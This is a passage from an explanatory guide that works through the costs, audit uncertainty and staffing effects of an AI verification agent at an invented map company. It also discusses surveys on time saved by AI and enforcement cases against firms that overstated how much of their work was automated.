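The map company saves 150.8 hours a month, worth $3,016 at $20 an hour. Whether the agent pays for itself also depends on what the company spends on models and software and on the harm from errors.

### The monthly bill

The table converts the whole invented example to dollars. An error costs $50, of which $3.33 is for ten minutes of rework and $46.67 is for other harm.

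| Monthly cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checking or reviewing cases | $5,000 | $1,667 |
| Auditing auto-cleared cases | $0 | $150 |
| Rework | $667 | $433 |
| Staff time on upkeep of the agent | $0 | $400 |
| Model and tool calls | $0 | $500 |
| Software upkeep, including engineers | $0 | $1,500 |
| Harm from errors beyond rework | $9,333 | $6,067 |
| Total | $15,000 | $10,717 |

The company gains about $4,280 a month. Only about $1,020 of this is a saving on wages and software ($3,016 − $500 − $1,500). The rest comes from making 70 fewer errors, and much of that benefit goes to café owners and their customers.

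The table leaves out appeals because it assumes that owners contest as many decisions as before. A marketplace that refuses sellers can't assume this. The 27 appeals in the earlier seller example would cost $270 at half an hour each, and there could be more appeals if the agent refuses more people.

The table also leaves out the cost of building the agent. If that was $30,000, the company would recover it in seven months counting the reduced harm, but in about 30 months counting only wages and software. Over 30 months, the company would probably change models several times and have to repeat its tests each time.

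Low volume or low wages can eliminate the saving. If the caseload halved while upkeep and audits stayed the same, the company would lose about $520 a month on wages and software. With the full caseload but reviewers who earn $5 an hour, the saved hours would be worth only $754, less than the $2,000 the company spends on models and software. At full caseload, the company breaks even on these costs when reviewers earn about $13 an hour.

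The $500 for model calls works out at five cents a check. Few operators publish what they pay per case. Kaddour and colleagues paid $0.23 for an ordinary AI review of a coding task. At that price, 10,000 checks would cost $2,300, and the $1,020 saving would become a loss of about $780. A place check should cost less than a coding review, but the company has to include failed runs, repeated runs and paid searches in its own figure.

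US firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). These averages cover every kind of AI, so they can't be turned into a price per check. The increase may reflect heavier use rather than higher prices, so it makes sense to track the cost per case separately from the total bill.

### How the audit decides the result

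The gain of $4,280 assumes that 1% of auto-cleared decisions are wrong, but the monthly audit of 300 cases is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.34% to 2.9%.

| Error rate among auto-cleared cases | Errors left in all 10,000 cases | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% (bottom of the audit interval) | 84 | Gain of $6,580 |
| 1.0% (best estimate) | 130 | Gain of $4,280 |
| 2.2% | 216 | About zero |
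| 2.9% (top of the audit interval) | 263 | Loss of $2,370 |

After one audit of this size, the company doesn't know whether the agent is making or losing money. If the true value is at the top of the interval, the agent would also leave more errors than the 200 that people made before.

A larger audit would settle the question. If the company audited 600 cases and found six errors, the upper end of the interval would fall just below the break-even rate of 2.2%. A full year of audits with the same error rate would lower it to 1.4%, at which the company would still gain about $2,900 a month. Another 300 audits cost $150 at 90 seconds each, or $500 if the auditor needs five minutes to phone each café. Both amounts are small compared with the $8,950 difference between the best and worst results in the table.

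The reviewers' catch rate is also uncertain. The range from the seeded-error test goes down to 67% of the errors they see. If the rate is 67% instead of 80%, another 39 errors get through and the gain falls by $1,950.

### When saved hours lower spending

Suppose the map company employs two reviewers for 160 hours a month each. The manual process took 283 of their 320 hours, and the work now takes 132.5, which one person can do. But the company pays both reviewers until one of them leaves, moves to another job or works fewer hours. Until then, the agent adds $2,000 a month to its spending. A company that pays an outside firm per case saves money immediately, unless the contract guarantees a minimum number of cases. A growing company can also save by not hiring people it would otherwise have needed.

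The two reviewers could instead use the 150.8 hours for about 6,000 more checks at 90 seconds each. If they checked random map records and 2% of the places had closed, those checks would include about 120 closures. They could also use the time to answer reports faster. Either use could be worth more than the wages, but neither reduces spending. The reviewers might also just work more slowly.

Workers often seem to slow down when AI saves them time. Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time a person saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of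 the savings as leisure at work.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It shows only that people who saved more time did not report larger increases in output, and it would also be pushed toward zero if people were guessing roughly at their time savings and output. Many workers can't raise their output, such as a reviewer who has only 40 cases in her queue, however fast she works.

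*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks and customer support, to official records of their pay and hours. Among those who used AI chatbots, 85% said they spent the time saved on other tasks. Some had new work checking AI output. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, pay and recorded hours had not changed detectably, and the data rule out average effects above 2%.

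The Danish records don't contradict the Korean survey, because official hours would not reveal a slower pace of work. They do show that employers had not used the saved time to cut paid hours. The records end in December 2024 and cover chatbots that help a worker, so agents that close cases alone could have a larger effect.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three, the executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so about half of the productivity gain would go to producing more and half to employing fewer people. Employees at the same kinds of firm, however, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

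These averages may hide larger changes in verification work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies in particular expected to reduce routine clerical jobs. According to government figures reported by the Daily Herald, the number of US customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. AI, offshoring and older kinds of automation may each have contributed to that fall.

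### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had, it said, reduced the number of calls. Staff told their union that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union, which said the bank would not disclose its call volumes, took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

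The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the jobs were not redundant, and that it had apologised to the staff. The staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payout. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

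The bot may have answered thousands of calls while even more came in from elsewhere, so the rise in calls doesn't prove that it failed. The bank mistook fewer calls per customer, or fewer calls in a quiet period, for a lasting drop in the work left for staff. It needed to forecast total calls and the share that staff would still have to answer.

The map company could make the same mistake. One reviewer is enough for 10,000 checks a month, but if the caseload rises by half, the work will take 185 hours and she has only 160. The company wouldn't notice this shortfall from the measured saving, because the agent would still be saving plenty of labour compared with the manual process.

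When a bank's call centre has too few staff, customers notice within minutes, but a map company can fall weeks behind on checking reports of closed places before anyone complains. In the meantime, rushed reviewers may approve more of the agent's mistakes. Because the company can't rely on complaints, it has to track the backlog and the share of the agent's mistakes that reviewers catch.

### Automation done by people

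Some companies have claimed savings from automation when people were still doing the work. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that this was false. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person to enter every order. A more advanced version, which Presto tested from June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

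Presto had advertised that over 95% of orders needed no intervention. That figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out the workers in the Philippines and India who typed in the orders. Even by this measure, the average in December 2023 was 85% across restaurants using Presto's own technology. Presto neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the law but imposed no fine after considering its financial condition.

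The map company could produce a similar figure without lying about any single case. If it sent its 3,000 escalated cases to an outside firm and counted only its own employees' reviews as human work, it could report an automation rate of 100%, even though people would still spend 83 hours a month on reviews. The rate is misleading unless it also counts contractors' cases as human work.

Prosecutors accuse the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of a more extreme version. Nate said its AI completed purchases on any shopping website without human help, except in unusual cases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the real automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say the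 founder raised more than $40 million during this time and restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *The First Real Test* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In June 2026, the firm described the SEC's parallel lawsuit as the first such AI case heading for trial instead of a settlement.

Quinn Emanuel also describes the case of Kubient, an advertising technology company that sold software that was supposed to detect fake views of online ads. The company claimed in its offering documents that the software had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that it had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

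Enforcement continued when the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, whose owners had advertised that its conversational AI could replace human customer service representatives, according to the FTC (2025). The complaint mostly concerned promises about earnings and refunds, and it is not clear how much work people still did. The defendants settled on 24 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The settlement bans them from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because they could not pay.

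In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged executives of another AI company with misleading investors about its finances. The case doesn't concern hidden human work, but Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) advises firms to check that any claim about automation matches their internal records. For a verification agent, those records would include contractors' hours and audit results.

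### Who loses the work

Outside reviewers are likely to lose work first. Ending a contract is usually quicker and cheaper than making employees redundant, and contractors may have no union to challenge the company's figures, as Commonwealth Bank's staff had. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research that found large drops in online freelance postings for tasks such as writing and coding, but verification work may not follow the same pattern.

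Reviewers who keep their work may earn less if the company pays by the case. At 90 seconds a check, a rate of $0.50 per case comes to $20 an hour. The cases that the agent escalates take 100 seconds, so the same rate comes to $18 an hour. Without the agent's research, they would take 160 seconds and reviewers would earn $11.25 an hour. The company therefore has to raise the rate per case or pay by the hour. Paying by the hour also gives reviewers less reason to hurry.

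Some displaced checkers can move into auditing cases, testing new versions of the agent or correcting its instructions, because they know what a misleading website or a duplicate record looks like. But there is much less of this work: the map company's agent removes 167 hours of checking a month and creates 27.5 hours of audits and upkeep. Most displaced staff would need to find work elsewhere in the company or with another employer, and an early warning would give them more time to do so.

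### Keeping reserve staff until the saving is confirmed

Letting staff go too early is expensive to undo, because experienced checkers may have found other jobs and their replacements need training. Commonwealth Bank offered all 45 people their jobs back within weeks. Information Age reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also had to rehire some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots.

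Keeping the second reviewer for a while is easier to justify if she helps confirm the saving. The map company could spend all 150.8 hours saved in one month on extra audits. At five minutes each, that is about 1,800 more cases, for a total of 2,100. If 1% of the 2,100 were wrong, the top of the interval would fall to about 1.5%, and the company would still gain around $2,500 a month at that error rate. The company would give up $3,016 in possible wage savings, but it would have this result in one month instead of the seven its ordinary audits would take.

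A three-month trial gives some evidence of how the agent will perform during a seasonal peak, after a change in fraudsters' tactics or with a new model version. One good month is not enough to show this. Before the trial starts, the company can set the conditions for cutting jobs. It might require that the agent would still save money at the top of the audit interval, that reviewers' catch rate has not fallen, and that the remaining staff could handle the highest caseload it expects. Setting a date for the decision also matters, because a reserve that nobody reviews can use up the whole saving.

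Larger teams can often shrink without dismissals. If 40 people check places and a fifth of them leave each year, the company can cut eight jobs in a year by not replacing those who leave. If it needs to hire again, it can fill the next vacancy.

Some reserve staffing is worth keeping permanently. If the map company has to switch the agent off for a week, people will need about 58 hours to do that week's checks by hand, which is too much for one reviewer. The company could let closure reports wait, but a US marketplace with ten days to verify a seller could not wait long. An employee who normally does other work but still checks a few cases each month could fill the gap, and could also decide appeals against colleagues' decisions.
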